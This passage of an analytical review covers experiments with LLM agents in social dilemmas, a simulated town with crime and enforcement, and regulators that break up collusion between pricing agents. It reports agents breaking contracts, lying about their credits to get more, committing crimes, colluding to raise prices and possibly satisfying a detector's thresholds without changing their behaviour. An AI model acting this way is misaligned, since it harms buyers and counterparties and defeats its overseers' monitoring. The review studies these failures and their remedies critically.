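The experiment set $\delta$ to 0.8, which gives four further rounds on average. The agents saw only the last three rounds, so a punishment might last only three rounds. Even then, a defector would lose 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points, more than it gained. When agents see such a shortened history, the theorem holds only in a weaker form, which does not require players to be willing to carry out the punishments they threaten.

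The theorem doesn't rule out an equilibrium in which everyone defects, since no agent gains by being the only one to change. An agent that delegates alone to the good mediator above earns the same as if it had defected, and signing a contract alone changes nothing because the contract needs every signature. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible under each mechanism, but not how often agents will reach it.

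### How much each mechanism achieved

The researchers rescaled the payoffs so that players earn 0 when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. They published averages over the four games. The other columns come from rescaling each game's payoffs in the same way.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's | Traveller's | Trust | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
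| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Contracts outperformed mediators almost entirely because of the public goods game. In the other three games, the two mechanisms were within 0.05 of each other. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, and a group of three players is more likely to include one of them.

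Reputation did badly, although in theory it offers the same incentive. Agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. They defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners who had just defected, so one defection could spread through a population whose members kept changing partners. Also giving agents information about their partners' past partners made things slightly worse.

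The trust scores have to be read differently from the rest, because once the investor hands over the money, the two players earn 20 points between them whether or not the partner shares it. The score of 0.67 under reputation therefore means that investors handed over the money about two thirds of the time, but it doesn't show how many of them got anything back.

Averages also don't show who gained from the contracts. In the public goods game, a player earns 1 point if nobody contributes and 1.5 if everyone does. With contracts, Qwen agents averaged 1.78 and Claude agents only 0.85, less than if nobody had contributed. The margins of error are large (0.29 and 0.62), but payments under a contract can leave some signatories worse off while the group does well. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

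### When better-earning models spread

People who use AI agents will probably switch to models that earn more. To simulate this, the researchers started with equal shares of the six models and let the shares of those that earned more grow over 1,000 steps. Average welfare rose to 0.99 under repetition and to 1.00 under both mediation and contracts. Without a mechanism, it fell from 0.07 to 0.02. The researchers could not run this test for reputation because agents in that setting kept changing partners.

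The gains in these simulations came from replacing models that handled a mechanism badly, not from agents learning. Under mediation, for example, GPT-4o earned 0.24 on the rescaled measure in the mixed population, compared with 0.85 or more for Claude and both versions of Gemini. With no mechanism, selection also removed GPT-4o, although it was the most cooperative model in that setting.

In one simulation of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen began as the second-best earner but finished second from last, because its earnings depended on models that selection was removing. These results are based on payoffs from three games per combination of models, so the near-perfect totals are more reliable than the order of the winners.

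### The quality of the proposals

Most of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was 80 to 89 percent in the trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and about 22 percent lower in the other two games. GPT-4o's designs often failed in both of those games, as did Qwen's in the Traveller's Dilemma and GPT-5.2's in the public goods game.

Under a stricter standard, a contract must make cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players do. In the public goods game, 94 percent of proposed contracts met this standard, as did 81 percent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The trust game was harder because its two players have different roles, but the contract attaches payments to actions rather than to players. Claude's contracts succeeded in that game 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 67 percent for the other models.

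The vote then filtered out many of the bad designs. In most settings, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70 to 90 percent of the time. The exceptions were mediators in the public goods game and contracts in the trust game. Once a contract had won the vote, all the players signed it even more often. Only one member of a group needs to propose a sound rule, as long as the others recognise it.

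### Who enforces the agreement

All of these results assume that enforcement is perfect and free. The program moved the points as soon as a signatory defected, and the mediator always acted as designed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracts raised the average payoff from 1.10 to 1.84 points, so a fee of 0.75 points per player would have wiped out the gain. In the public goods game, a fee of 0.42 points would have been enough to do so.

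Unreliable enforcement weakens a contract. If a defector owes $x$ points but the payment is collected only with probability $q$, a player who maximises expected points does better by cooperating only if $qx > 1$. A payment of 2 points therefore works if enforcement succeeds more than half the time, and a payment of 10 works if it succeeds more than a tenth of the time. However, a player wrongly judged to have defected loses much more under the larger payment.

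Without enforcement, LLM agents often break contracts. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), two agents negotiated a catering contract in ordinary language and then carried it out over several weeks of simulated payments and deliveries. Prices varied, food spoiled and deliveries went missing. Agents broke agreements with cooperative partners in 16 to 90 percent of episodes, and making the contracts easier to fulfil did not stop them. Telling agents not to break the contract, or describing institutional incentives to keep it, lowered the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, but the agents earned significantly less.

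These contracts were also harder to write than a list of payments. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of nine model pairings agreed on contracts that benefited both sides. Agents rarely specified what should happen if something went wrong unless the prompt asked them to.

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, built some of the tools that enforcement needs. In their game, two players cross a board of coloured squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each square, and each starts without chips of the other's colour. They can promise to pay for each other's moves, but either can break the promise. The researchers then added contracts that the players negotiated themselves.

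In one version, a language model turned the agreement into a structured list of payments, both players approved the list, and the program carried it out. A player who could not make a promised payment scored zero. In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and a judge model reread the whole negotiation every turn to decide whether the agreement covered the next move. Contracts could improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved. Using the judge did not reduce anyone's score, although someone would have to pay for or run a real judge.

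Whoever runs a contract or mediator also has to be honest. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) found that a central host protected the agents in a simulated town only as long as the host did not cheat.

### A mediator in a marketplace

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested mediators and contracts in a longer and less tidy setting. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 traded for 200 rounds. Each could make one of three goods, losing 1 point per unit made, and gained 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two. An agent that made two units, swapped them for one of each good it needed and consumed both earned 6 − 2 = 4 points. An agent that received an offer could also take the goods and deliver nothing.

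Agents could always talk, and they remembered how their partners had behaved. Saboteurs programmed to cheat on every trade joined after rounds 50, 100 and 150, until they made up 16 of the 34 traders. The table shows points per honest agent, added up over the rounds.

| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50, no saboteurs | Rounds 151–200, 16 saboteurs | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
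| Choosing new trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator with rising fines | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Talk only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Court | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The agents voted on the mediator's design at the start, then chose for each trade whether to use it. If both sides delegated to it, neither could cheat. They used the mediator for 57.8 percent of trades, and honest agents did not cheat one another in the rest. Ng and Shen conclude that preventing defection works better than punishing it.

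Their explanation for the poor results of sanctions and the court is less convincing. They suggest that agents left the sanctioning to others and that filing fees deterred them from using the court. But an unused power to punish does not lower anyone's earnings, so those groups should have earned about as much as the groups that could only talk. Instead, they fell far behind before the first saboteur arrived.

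Heavy use of sanctions would explain the gap better. A sanction took 1 point from the punisher and 3 from the target. In the first 50 rounds, agents with this power earned 2.6 points a round less than agents who could only talk, which is what they would lose if each used about 0.65 points a round to sanction others. Each successful complaint to the court also lost the group 3 points, because it took 1 from the filer and 5 from the defendant but returned only 3 to the victim. The extra rules may also have made agents warier of trading.

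Contracts did worse than talk alone, although they had succeeded in the four dilemmas. Each trade needed its own contract, and agents rejected or ignored 1,448 of the 4,817 they drew up. Of the 3,330 that came due, agents broke 21.3 percent and had to give the victim 6 points each time. Contracts also had less room to improve results here, because agents who met the same partners repeatedly were already trading well. Ng and Shen also attribute the result to the low number of trades, but groups that could only talk earned less than groups with a mediator despite making one and a half times as many trades.

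The comparison may favour the mediator. Its prompt called delegation the agent's "strongest tool against defection", and agents saw a sound example of a mediator design before proposing their own. The mediator also charged nothing for the roughly 4,800 trades it handled, and a fee of about 1.3 points per trade would have cancelled its lead over talk alone. Each mechanism had only one run, and all runs used the same model.

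In a second set of runs, the researchers gave the saboteurs a language model and improved their instructions over six versions. The most damaging saboteurs mentioned real trades and added suspicions that nobody could check, such as claiming that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. This lowered honest agents' earnings by 13.3 percent, to 1,350. The prompt also told saboteurs to vote for a weaker mediator, but the only vote had apparently taken place 50 rounds before they arrived. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a mediator would survive if saboteurs attacked the vote that creates it.

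### Hundreds of agents and no institution

Selection made the mechanisms in the four dilemmas more effective, but it can reduce cooperation where there are no such mechanisms. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) studied populations of 512 agents with no contracts, mediators, punishment or communication.

Asking a language model for every move would have been too expensive at this scale, so the researchers had three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, describe strategies in words and turn them into code. They asked for a selfish strategy in half the prompts and for one that served the group in the other half. Agents then played twenty-round games, seeing only how many players had cooperated in the previous round. After each set of games, agents compared earnings and might copy one another's model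 and attitude, by the same rule as in the diner's dilemma.

The researchers ran 2,000 generations of this in three games. The first was a public goods game with a multiplier of 2. The second was a collective risk game, in which everyone gains if at least half the group contributes. In the third, players share a resource that regrows. Welfare is measured from 0 percent for the worst possible total to 100 percent for the best.

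| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Selfish share, groups of 4 | Selfish share, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 60% | 89% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 82% | 91% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 44% | 81% |

In the public goods game, part of the difference between small and large groups comes from the return on contributions. A player who contributes 1 point gets back 0.5 in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Chance also helps small groups. If half the population is cooperative, one in 16 groups of 4 will contain only cooperative agents, while a group of 64 almost never will. These fully cooperative groups earn a lot, and others copy them.

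An agent that earned less than another by a tenth of the full scale copied it 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent when their earnings were equal. Small advantages were still enough for selfish strategies to take over large groups. Willis and colleagues found that the results depended on how strongly earnings influenced copying, but the risk was greater in larger groups in every case.

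They conclude that large populations of agents need institutions to support cooperation, but they did not test any. Contracts and mediators worked in the four dilemmas with two or three players, where a contract needed every player's signature. If each agent signs a good contract 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, a group of 3 will adopt it in 86 percent of cases and a group of 64 in only 4 percent. A contract for a large group would therefore have to take effect without everyone's signature, which would let some agents free ride on those who signed.

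## Punishing and preventing crime in a simulated town

A mediator protects a trade by making it impossible for either side to cheat. A society can also leave a crime possible but punish whoever commits it, hoping the threat will deter others. Most experiments test only one of these approaches. A study from November 2026 compared both in the same simulated town, a copy of a town where nobody had enforced the laws.

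### Laws without enforcement

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that the company Emergence AI ran for 15 days at a time. Ten agents live in a town with more than 40 places, including a town hall, a library and a police station. They have over 120 tools for moving around, talking, writing, doing research and voting. The agents constantly lose energy and die when it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. To earn them, agents present their achievements to one another and vote on who deserves a grant.

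The town starts with a five-article constitution, which the agents can amend. A proposal passes with the support of 70 percent of all agents, and the system can then carry out decisions such as removing an agent. But nothing enforces the criminal law. The tools for punching, stealing and arson carry a warning that the act is illegal, but any agent can use them. Agents can report crimes at the police station, though Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that the reports had no effect. The prompt lists punching and intimidation among the ways to regain "Influence", one of the agents' four needs, but also states that physical violence is criminal.

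Emergence AI ran five simulated towns, four on a different model each and the fifth on a mixture of those models. The crime totals are the team's figures, as quoted by IFLScience.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 12 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 0 |
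| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The towns with the most crime did not have the most deaths. All ten Gemini agents survived in a town with 683 crimes, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed two crimes and died within a week, according to Gizmodo. Fortune (2026) reported that the Grok town's 183 crimes ended in extinction within four days, but the crimes may not have caused the deaths. Hyland-Wood and colleagues concluded from the released logs that agents in these towns apparently died from lack of energy.

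The totals are also approximate. Akkil and colleagues report 352 crimes in the mixed town, but their breakdown adds up to 237. They ran each kind of town several times and found the same general pattern, but published detailed results for only one run of each.

### What 98 percent approval means

Agents in the Claude town cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98 percent of the votes were in favour. Akkil and colleagues call this "stable deliberative governance", although they consider approval rates of 55 to 85 percent healthy and anything higher a sign of rubber-stamping. The Gemini town fell within the healthy range, and its voters rejected 27 percent of proposals, according to Gizmodo. It also had the most crime, so approval rates are evidently a poor guide to how well a town governs itself.

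The voting rule helps explain the high figure. A proposal needed seven supporters out of ten, and its author counted automatically, so it passed once six others voted for it. The agents cast an average of 5.7 votes per proposal, which suggests that voting usually stopped around then. Three opponents who stayed silent or arrived late would not appear in the count. A proposal can therefore have 100 percent approval among voters but the support of only 70 percent of the town.

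All ten agents also ran on the same model, so they were likely to judge proposals in similar ways. Agents regained Influence when their proposals passed, which gave them a reason to support one another's. The prompt told them to weigh the pros and cons and not to vote for everything, so they were not simply following instructions.

Some of the laws placed little burden on anyone, such as a rule that public research claims must be testable, though another taxed inactive agents. Votes on who should bear a serious loss would test the town's politics better. Rehm's fishing agents, for example, rarely approved laws that named a member for removal.

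Agents in the Claude town were not always honest, despite its lack of crime. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' statements against the credit records and confirmed 18 cases there in which an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none while it still held some. The mixed town had seven such cases, and no other town had more than four. These counts exaggerate the difference, because a false claim sent to five agents counts as five cases. The automatic classifier flagged no deception in the Claude town during the first nine days, so a one-week experiment would have missed it.

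### Adding enforcement to the town

Emergence AI has not released the program that runs its town, so Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt it from the published prompts, agent profiles and logs. They work at CoordX, which is developing a protocol for shared records. Two of them designed the protocol and all three designed its system of rules, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the protocol works. To limit the influence of this interest, they registered their hypotheses before each of four studies and published the results of all 79 runs.

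Every agent ran on a non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20, which the researchers chose because the original Grok town had been so violent. They ran each set of rules only three or five times, for two or three simulated days each time. The agents had 39 tools, and intimidation now counted as a crime alongside punching, theft and arson. After the first study, the researchers raised the rewards for crime until the town without enforcement had at least ten crimes a day. The amount of crime therefore depends partly on the rewards they chose, so the comparisons between sets of rules are more informative.

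In the first study, keeping a signed record of every action did not stop crime by itself. Refusing the crime tools stopped it completely, but one of the three crime-free towns still collapsed. Seven of its ten agents died from lack of energy. Some agents in the study had credits when they died but had stopped recharging. The researchers added an automatic recharge before the next study.

Study 2 compared four sets of rules, which the prompts described truthfully:

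- **No enforcement.** Agents could commit crimes without any official consequences.
- **Punishment with uncertain proof.** A victim or witness could report a crime at the police station. The program upheld a correct report with a probability based on how often police in New South Wales, Australia, take legal action, from 6.5 percent for arson to 48.6 percent for intimidation.
- **Punishment with certain proof.** Every action left a signed record, so the program upheld every report of a real crime.
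- **Prevention.** The program refused any attempt to use a crime tool.

The table gives totals for five three-day runs. Anchor is an agent with instructions in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations.

| Rules | Crimes | Crimes without Anchor's | Reports | Reports upheld | Later crimes against reporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
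| Punishment, uncertain proof | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 | 28 |
| Punishment, certain proof | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 33 |
| Prevention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Total crime was more than a third higher with punishment than without enforcement. But runs under the same rules varied widely, from 2 to 123 crimes when proof was certain, so these totals do not show that punishment caused more crime.

Anchor committed 652 of the 718 crimes. Its total rose from 152 without enforcement to about 250 under either form of punishment, while the other nine agents committed at most half as many crimes as they did without enforcement. Punishment may therefore have worked on most of the agents. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as more of the conflict it was supposed to create.

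When the program blocked crimes, agents still attempted 37 over the five runs, and Anchor made 36 of those attempts. The other nine agents made one attempt between them, compared with the 39 crimes they committed without enforcement. They may have believed the prompt, or had less reason to retaliate because nobody could hurt them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues emphasise that Anchor kept trying, but it tried only about a quarter as often as it had offended without enforcement, so its behaviour also seems to have depended on the rules.

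### Why punishment was a weak threat

The program upheld reports of only 17 of the 267 crimes with uncertain proof and 11 of the 260 with certain proof. Reliable proof made little difference because victims rarely walked to the police station to report crimes. As with an unreliably enforced contract, the penalty deters an offender only if its size times the chance of incurring it exceeds the gain. Here, an offender is punished only if someone reports the crime and the program upholds the report.

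Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that an agent gained 80 Influence from each intimidation, the most common crime, and lost 210 if a report against it was upheld. At Study 2's rates, the expected penalty was about 13 with uncertain proof and 9 with certain proof. An agent that cared only about Influence should therefore have kept intimidating others.

In Study 3, agents could report crimes from anywhere, and they reported about a third. The program upheld 42 percent of reports when proof was uncertain and 92 percent when it was certain; the other 8 percent did not match any crime. The expected penalty rose to about 34 with uncertain proof and about 69 with certain proof, still less than the gain of 80. Even with certain proof, the penalty would have needed to be about 240 to make intimidation unprofitable.

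A larger penalty might not have helped if the agents did not care much about Influence. Study 2 also included towns in which Influence had no effect. These towns had less crime in three of the six paired comparisons and more in the other three.

Agents who reported crimes risked retaliation. After the 28 upheld reports in Study 2, offenders committed 61 crimes against the agents who had reported them, although 25 of these occurred in a single run. Offenders committed another 32 such crimes in Study 3. Everyone benefits if a report restrains an offender, but the reporter bears the risk of retaliation, so agents have a reason to leave reporting to others. This is second-order free riding again, even though the program imposes the penalty.

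Anchor received 54 of the 57 penalties in Study 3. The median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour.

### Did it work on everyone else?

Each run in Study 3 lasted two days instead of three, so the table compares crimes per day. It counts only crimes committed by the nine agents other than Anchor.

| Rules | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 2.6 | Not tested |
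| Punishment, uncertain proof | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Punishment, certain proof | 0.6 | 1.1 |

These figures weaken the case that punishment deterred the others. With uncertain proof, agents reported twice the share of crimes in Study 3 that they did in Study 2, but crime among the nine more than doubled, to slightly above what it had been without any enforcement. The comparison between studies is rough because crime may change during a run and Study 3 had no town without enforcement.

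The advantage of certain proof is more consistent, since the nine agents committed fewer crimes with it in both studies. But the prompt in those towns also told agents that "a reported crime is always proven". Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that this sentence, rather than the proof itself, may have reduced the number of crimes.

Crime in the original Grok town was less concentrated in one agent. According to Akkil and colleagues, five agents had committed violations by the end of the first day. The risk researcher broke the law in 3.6 percent of its actions, slightly below the town's average of 4.6 percent. The newer model or the changes to the town may explain why Anchor dominated the rebuilt version. Either way, the experiment mainly tests punishment on one agent instructed to seek conflict, and a town with several ordinary offenders might respond differently.

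### When the threat is part of the question

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Law in Silico*, found a much stronger response to the threat of punishment. They gave language models profiles of 10,000 simulated people, including age, income, education and drug use. The models predicted what each person would do in three situations: seeing a luxury handbag they could not afford, being shoved in a bar, and being offered money for sex.

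The prompt described the punishment for the illegal choice at one of six levels, from none to many years in prison. Crime rose sharply when the prompt said there would be no consequences and fell as the punishment became harsher. None of the simulated people broke the law when the punishment was at the fourth level (one to two years in prison for theft) or higher.

These results come from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which predicted little crime. Even when the prompt did not mention punishment, only 1.2 percent of the people in one simulated country stole the bag and 0.25 percent attacked the man in the bar. With Llama 3.3 70B, 12 percent attacked the man.

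The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of severity. Wang and colleagues describe the mildest level as one where "people rarely get in trouble" and a harsher one as making serious consequences "likely", so the chance of punishment seems to rise with its severity. This matters because research on people has found that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than severe punishment does.

Each simulated person also made only one choice per situation, so none could learn, as the agents in the rebuilt town could, that most crimes went unpunished. The model had to predict how a person would behave, so its answers may reflect what it has learned about human deterrence rather than how an agent would pursue its own goals. An agent like Anchor, whose profile rewards conflict, is a much harder test of deterrence.

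### When the enforcer cheats

In the first three studies of the rebuilt town, one honest program enforced the rules. For Study 4, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations. In half of the 20 runs, one organisation hosted the town, refused crimes and judged reports. In the other half, the organisations shared a record that each could check for itself, and an agent's action needed the approval of every organisation except its own.

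| Enforcement | Crimes | False accusations upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Central host, honest | 0 | None made |
| Central host, cheating | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, all honest | 0 | None made |
| Shared record, one organisation cheating | 0 | 0 of 55 |

An honest central host protected everyone as well as the shared record did. A cheating host rejected all 42 complaints against its own agents and punished innocent agents from the other organisations. It also failed to protect its own side, since Anchor committed all 71 crimes and 39 of the victims belonged to Anchor's organisation.

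These outcomes follow from the rules, and the researchers had listed them in advance as checks that the simulation was working. They did not know how the agents would react, but they expected the victims to stop reporting crimes or to strike back. Neither happened. Agents from the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although the host had upheld none. Nobody proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation.

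Workers in another of Wang and colleagues' experiments did react to a corrupt court. A company and three workers, all played by DeepSeek's model, could negotiate, sue each other or take other action over four simulated months. When the court or legislature was about to favour the workers, the program reversed the decision 70 percent of the time. The workers filed an average of 3.7 lawsuits per run, compared with 7 without the corruption, while the company filed 4.3, compared with 0.8. The workers had alternatives to the courts, such as strikes and sabotage, which may be why they gave up on lawsuits more readily than the town's agents gave up on complaints.

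The shared record has not been tested as severely, because only one organisation cheated and the agents could not attack the system itself. Requiring every other organisation's approval could also let any one of them block legitimate actions, and the researchers did not test what happens if one abuses this power.

### The limits of prevention

Like mediation and restitution, prevention does not depend on what an agent wants, but the program can block only acts it recognises. When the first study of the rebuilt town allowed a limited number of each crime, agents in one run used up their allowance for intimidation and switched to punching. The company in Wang and colleagues' experiment likewise found new ways to exploit its workers whenever the law closed a loophole.

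A ban on crime tools would not have stopped the Claude agents from lying about their credits either, because they lied in ordinary messages. Prevention also had unusually little downside in the rebuilt town, since the four forbidden tools existed only for committing crimes. In most real settings, the same action can be honest or harmful depending on the circumstances, so a rule strict enough to stop the harm may also block useful work. Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure this effect.

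Preventing crime does not keep agents alive either. In Study 4, seven agents died in four runs that had no crime, while none died in the five runs where the cheating host allowed 71 crimes.

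## A regulator that breaks up collusion between trading agents

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers wanted more cooperation, but cooperation between competing sellers can harm buyers. If the sellers all agree to make less, they can charge more, and buyers who had no part in the agreement pay the higher prices.

### What a cartel does to buyers

Suppose two sellers make the same product at no cost and sell it at a price of $12 - Q$, where $Q$ is the total number of units they make. This is Cournot competition, in which sellers choose quantities and the market sets the price. If the other seller makes $q_2$ units, the first earns $q_1(12 - q_1 - q_2)$, which is highest when $q_1 = (12 - q_2)/2$. When each makes 4 units, neither can earn more by changing only its own quantity. The price is then 4, and together they earn 32.

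Buyers gain as well, because most of them pay less than the product is worth to them. The first unit is worth almost 12 to its buyer and the eighth is worth 4, so at a price of 4 the buyers' surplus is 8 × 8 / 2 = 32. A cartel would make 6 units and sell them at 6.

| | Units | Price | Sellers' earnings | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two competing sellers | 8 | 4 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
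| Cartel | 6 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 54 |

The sellers gain 4 and the buyers lose 14. The difference of 10 is what the last two units, which the sellers no longer make, were worth to buyers. Counting only the sellers' earnings would make the cartel look like a success.

Colluding sellers face an ordinary social dilemma. Each cartel member makes 3 units and earns 18. If one makes 4.5 instead, it earns 20.25 and its partner earns 13.5. Peer punishment, usually a price war, can deter this. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an experiment in which Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer rewound a simulated market and added a concern about price wars to an LLM agent's notes. The agent then charged more. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) tests for this kind of enforcement among sellers instead of judging them by their prices.

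### A prohibition and a regulator

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether a regulator could break up collusion between trading agents. They used the market from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which two firms sell two products. Each product's price starts at 100 dollars and falls by 50 cents for every unit of it the firms make. One firm makes product A for 40 dollars a unit and product B for 50, and the other firm has these costs reversed. Each can make up to 100 units a round. The agents see past prices, quantities and profits and keep notes, but cannot send each other messages. In the original experiment, agents with these costs divided the market in all ten reported runs, each making almost nothing but its cheaper product.

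The new study compared three regimes:

- **No governance.** The prompt told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit.
- **Written prohibition.** The prompt also banned collusion, market division and holding back output, and warned that the firm's decisions might be monitored.
- **Enforced rules.** A program watched the market and imposed penalties, and each firm received a notice of its standing every round.

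The agents were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with itself and with each of the others. Each of the six pairings played 15 runs under each regime, for 90 runs per regime.

### From a signal to a fine

The enforced rules are set out in a public file that lists every status a firm can have, every permitted change of status and the penalty for each change. The program can do only what the file allows, and it records each step in a permanent log. Outsiders can check the log, which would help to expose a dishonest host like the one in the simulated town.

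A detector with fixed thresholds looks for four signals. Both firms may change output in the same direction at once, or their outputs may stay suspiciously similar for several rounds. One firm may dominate a product, or a firm may make mostly one product. If a signal appears, the detector opens a case, and the firm can move up a ladder:

1. A **warning** costs nothing and expires if the firm's behaviour improves.
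2. A **fine** takes 35 percent of the round's profit, then 75 and finally 100 percent for repeated violations, with a minimum of 200 dollars.
3. A **suspension** forces the firm to produce nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

A firm earns a credit after two clean rounds and can use it to lower its fine by one level, but not while the market for either product remains too concentrated. The measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. Two firms with equal shares score 0.5 and a monopoly scores 1. Competition in this market gives 0.54, and the rules require 0.65 or less.

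Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use the same condition as in the simulated town, that the penalty times the chance of incurring it must be at least as large as the gain. With the published costs and prices, a firm earns 1,444 dollars a round under competition and 1,800 in a perfect cartel, a gain of 356 dollars. A 35 percent fine on 1,800 dollars is 630 dollars, which deters a purely selfish firm if the chance of paying it is above 56 percent. For a 100 percent fine, a 20 percent chance is enough.

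### What the regulator changed

The study sorts runs into tiers from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). The tier depends on how far the concentration index and specialisation exceed their values under competition. Specialisation measures how unevenly a firm divides its output between the two products.

| | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
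| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Concentration above competition | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above competition | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Both firms' profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The enforced rules lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. The written prohibition lowered it from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok agents but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents.

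The regulator took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. If the firms had believed the threat from the start, the regulator would have had far less to do. The fines need not be a loss to society, since a government could spend the money on something useful.

We also cannot tell how much of the change came from the fines. Firms received notices with the instruction to "diversify across commodities" and a report on their progress every round, whereas the written prohibition never changed. A fourth regime with the same notices but no fines would have separated the effect of the fines from that of the feedback.

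### Whether buyers gained

The published results omit prices and buyers' surplus, and the collusion tier is a poor substitute for them. The table applies the study's definitions to four possible outcomes. The first column gives each firm's output of each product, with the lower-cost firm first. Dollar amounts are per round for both products combined.

| Output of each product | Price | Firms' profit | Buyers' surplus | Total | Tier |
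|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition: 46.7 + 26.7 | 63.3 | 2,889 | 2,689 | 5,578 | 0 |
| Perfect cartel: 60 + 0 | 70.0 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 5,400 | 4 |
| Lopsided: 80 + 5 | 57.5 | 2,875 | 3,613 | 6,488 | 4 |
| Equal cartel: 30 + 30 | 70.0 | 3,000 | 1,800 | 4,800 | 0 |

The lopsided outcome counts as severe collusion, although buyers pay less and the firms earn slightly less than they would under competition. Agents in the original experiment often settled near 80 and 5, so the example is realistic. Specialising also saves money, because each product comes mostly from the firm that makes it for 40 dollars.

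The equal cartel has the opposite problem. It scores 0, even though buyers pay as much as under the perfect cartel and each firm earns more than it would by competing. The detector might pick up the similarity between the two outputs, but the tier would show nothing wrong. Firms that diversified to avoid fines could have moved toward an equal cartel. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to satisfy the thresholds without changing what the thresholds are supposed to measure.

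The profit figures are inconclusive. The study reports a "profit excess" of 26.6 without governance, but this figure overstates any cartel gain because it compares a whole run's profit with the competitive profit of a single round. The study does not state how many rounds a run lasted. One of the published notices comes from round 25, so runs lasted at least that long, and the firms earned at most 11 percent more than they would have under competition. If the runs lasted 28 rounds or more, the firms earned less than under competition. At 50 rounds, the length of the original experiment, they would have earned little more than half the competitive profit, presumably because they produced too much.

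Profits were 16 percent lower under the enforced rules than without governance. Fines probably explain part of this. The average of 4.7 fines per run would account for about half of the fall if each had taken a full round's competitive profit. The rest could come from lower prices, which help buyers, or from firms making more of the product that costs them 50 dollars to make, with no benefit to anyone.

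### Penalties tied to the price

Garra measured prices directly in an experiment where two agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds. The competitive price would be 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.93. Garra used a prompt that tended to produce high prices and tried three remedies, with seven runs each.

| Remedy | Mean price | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.47 |
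| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 1.47 |
| Damages for overcharging | 1.51 | 1.47 |
| A third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.38 |

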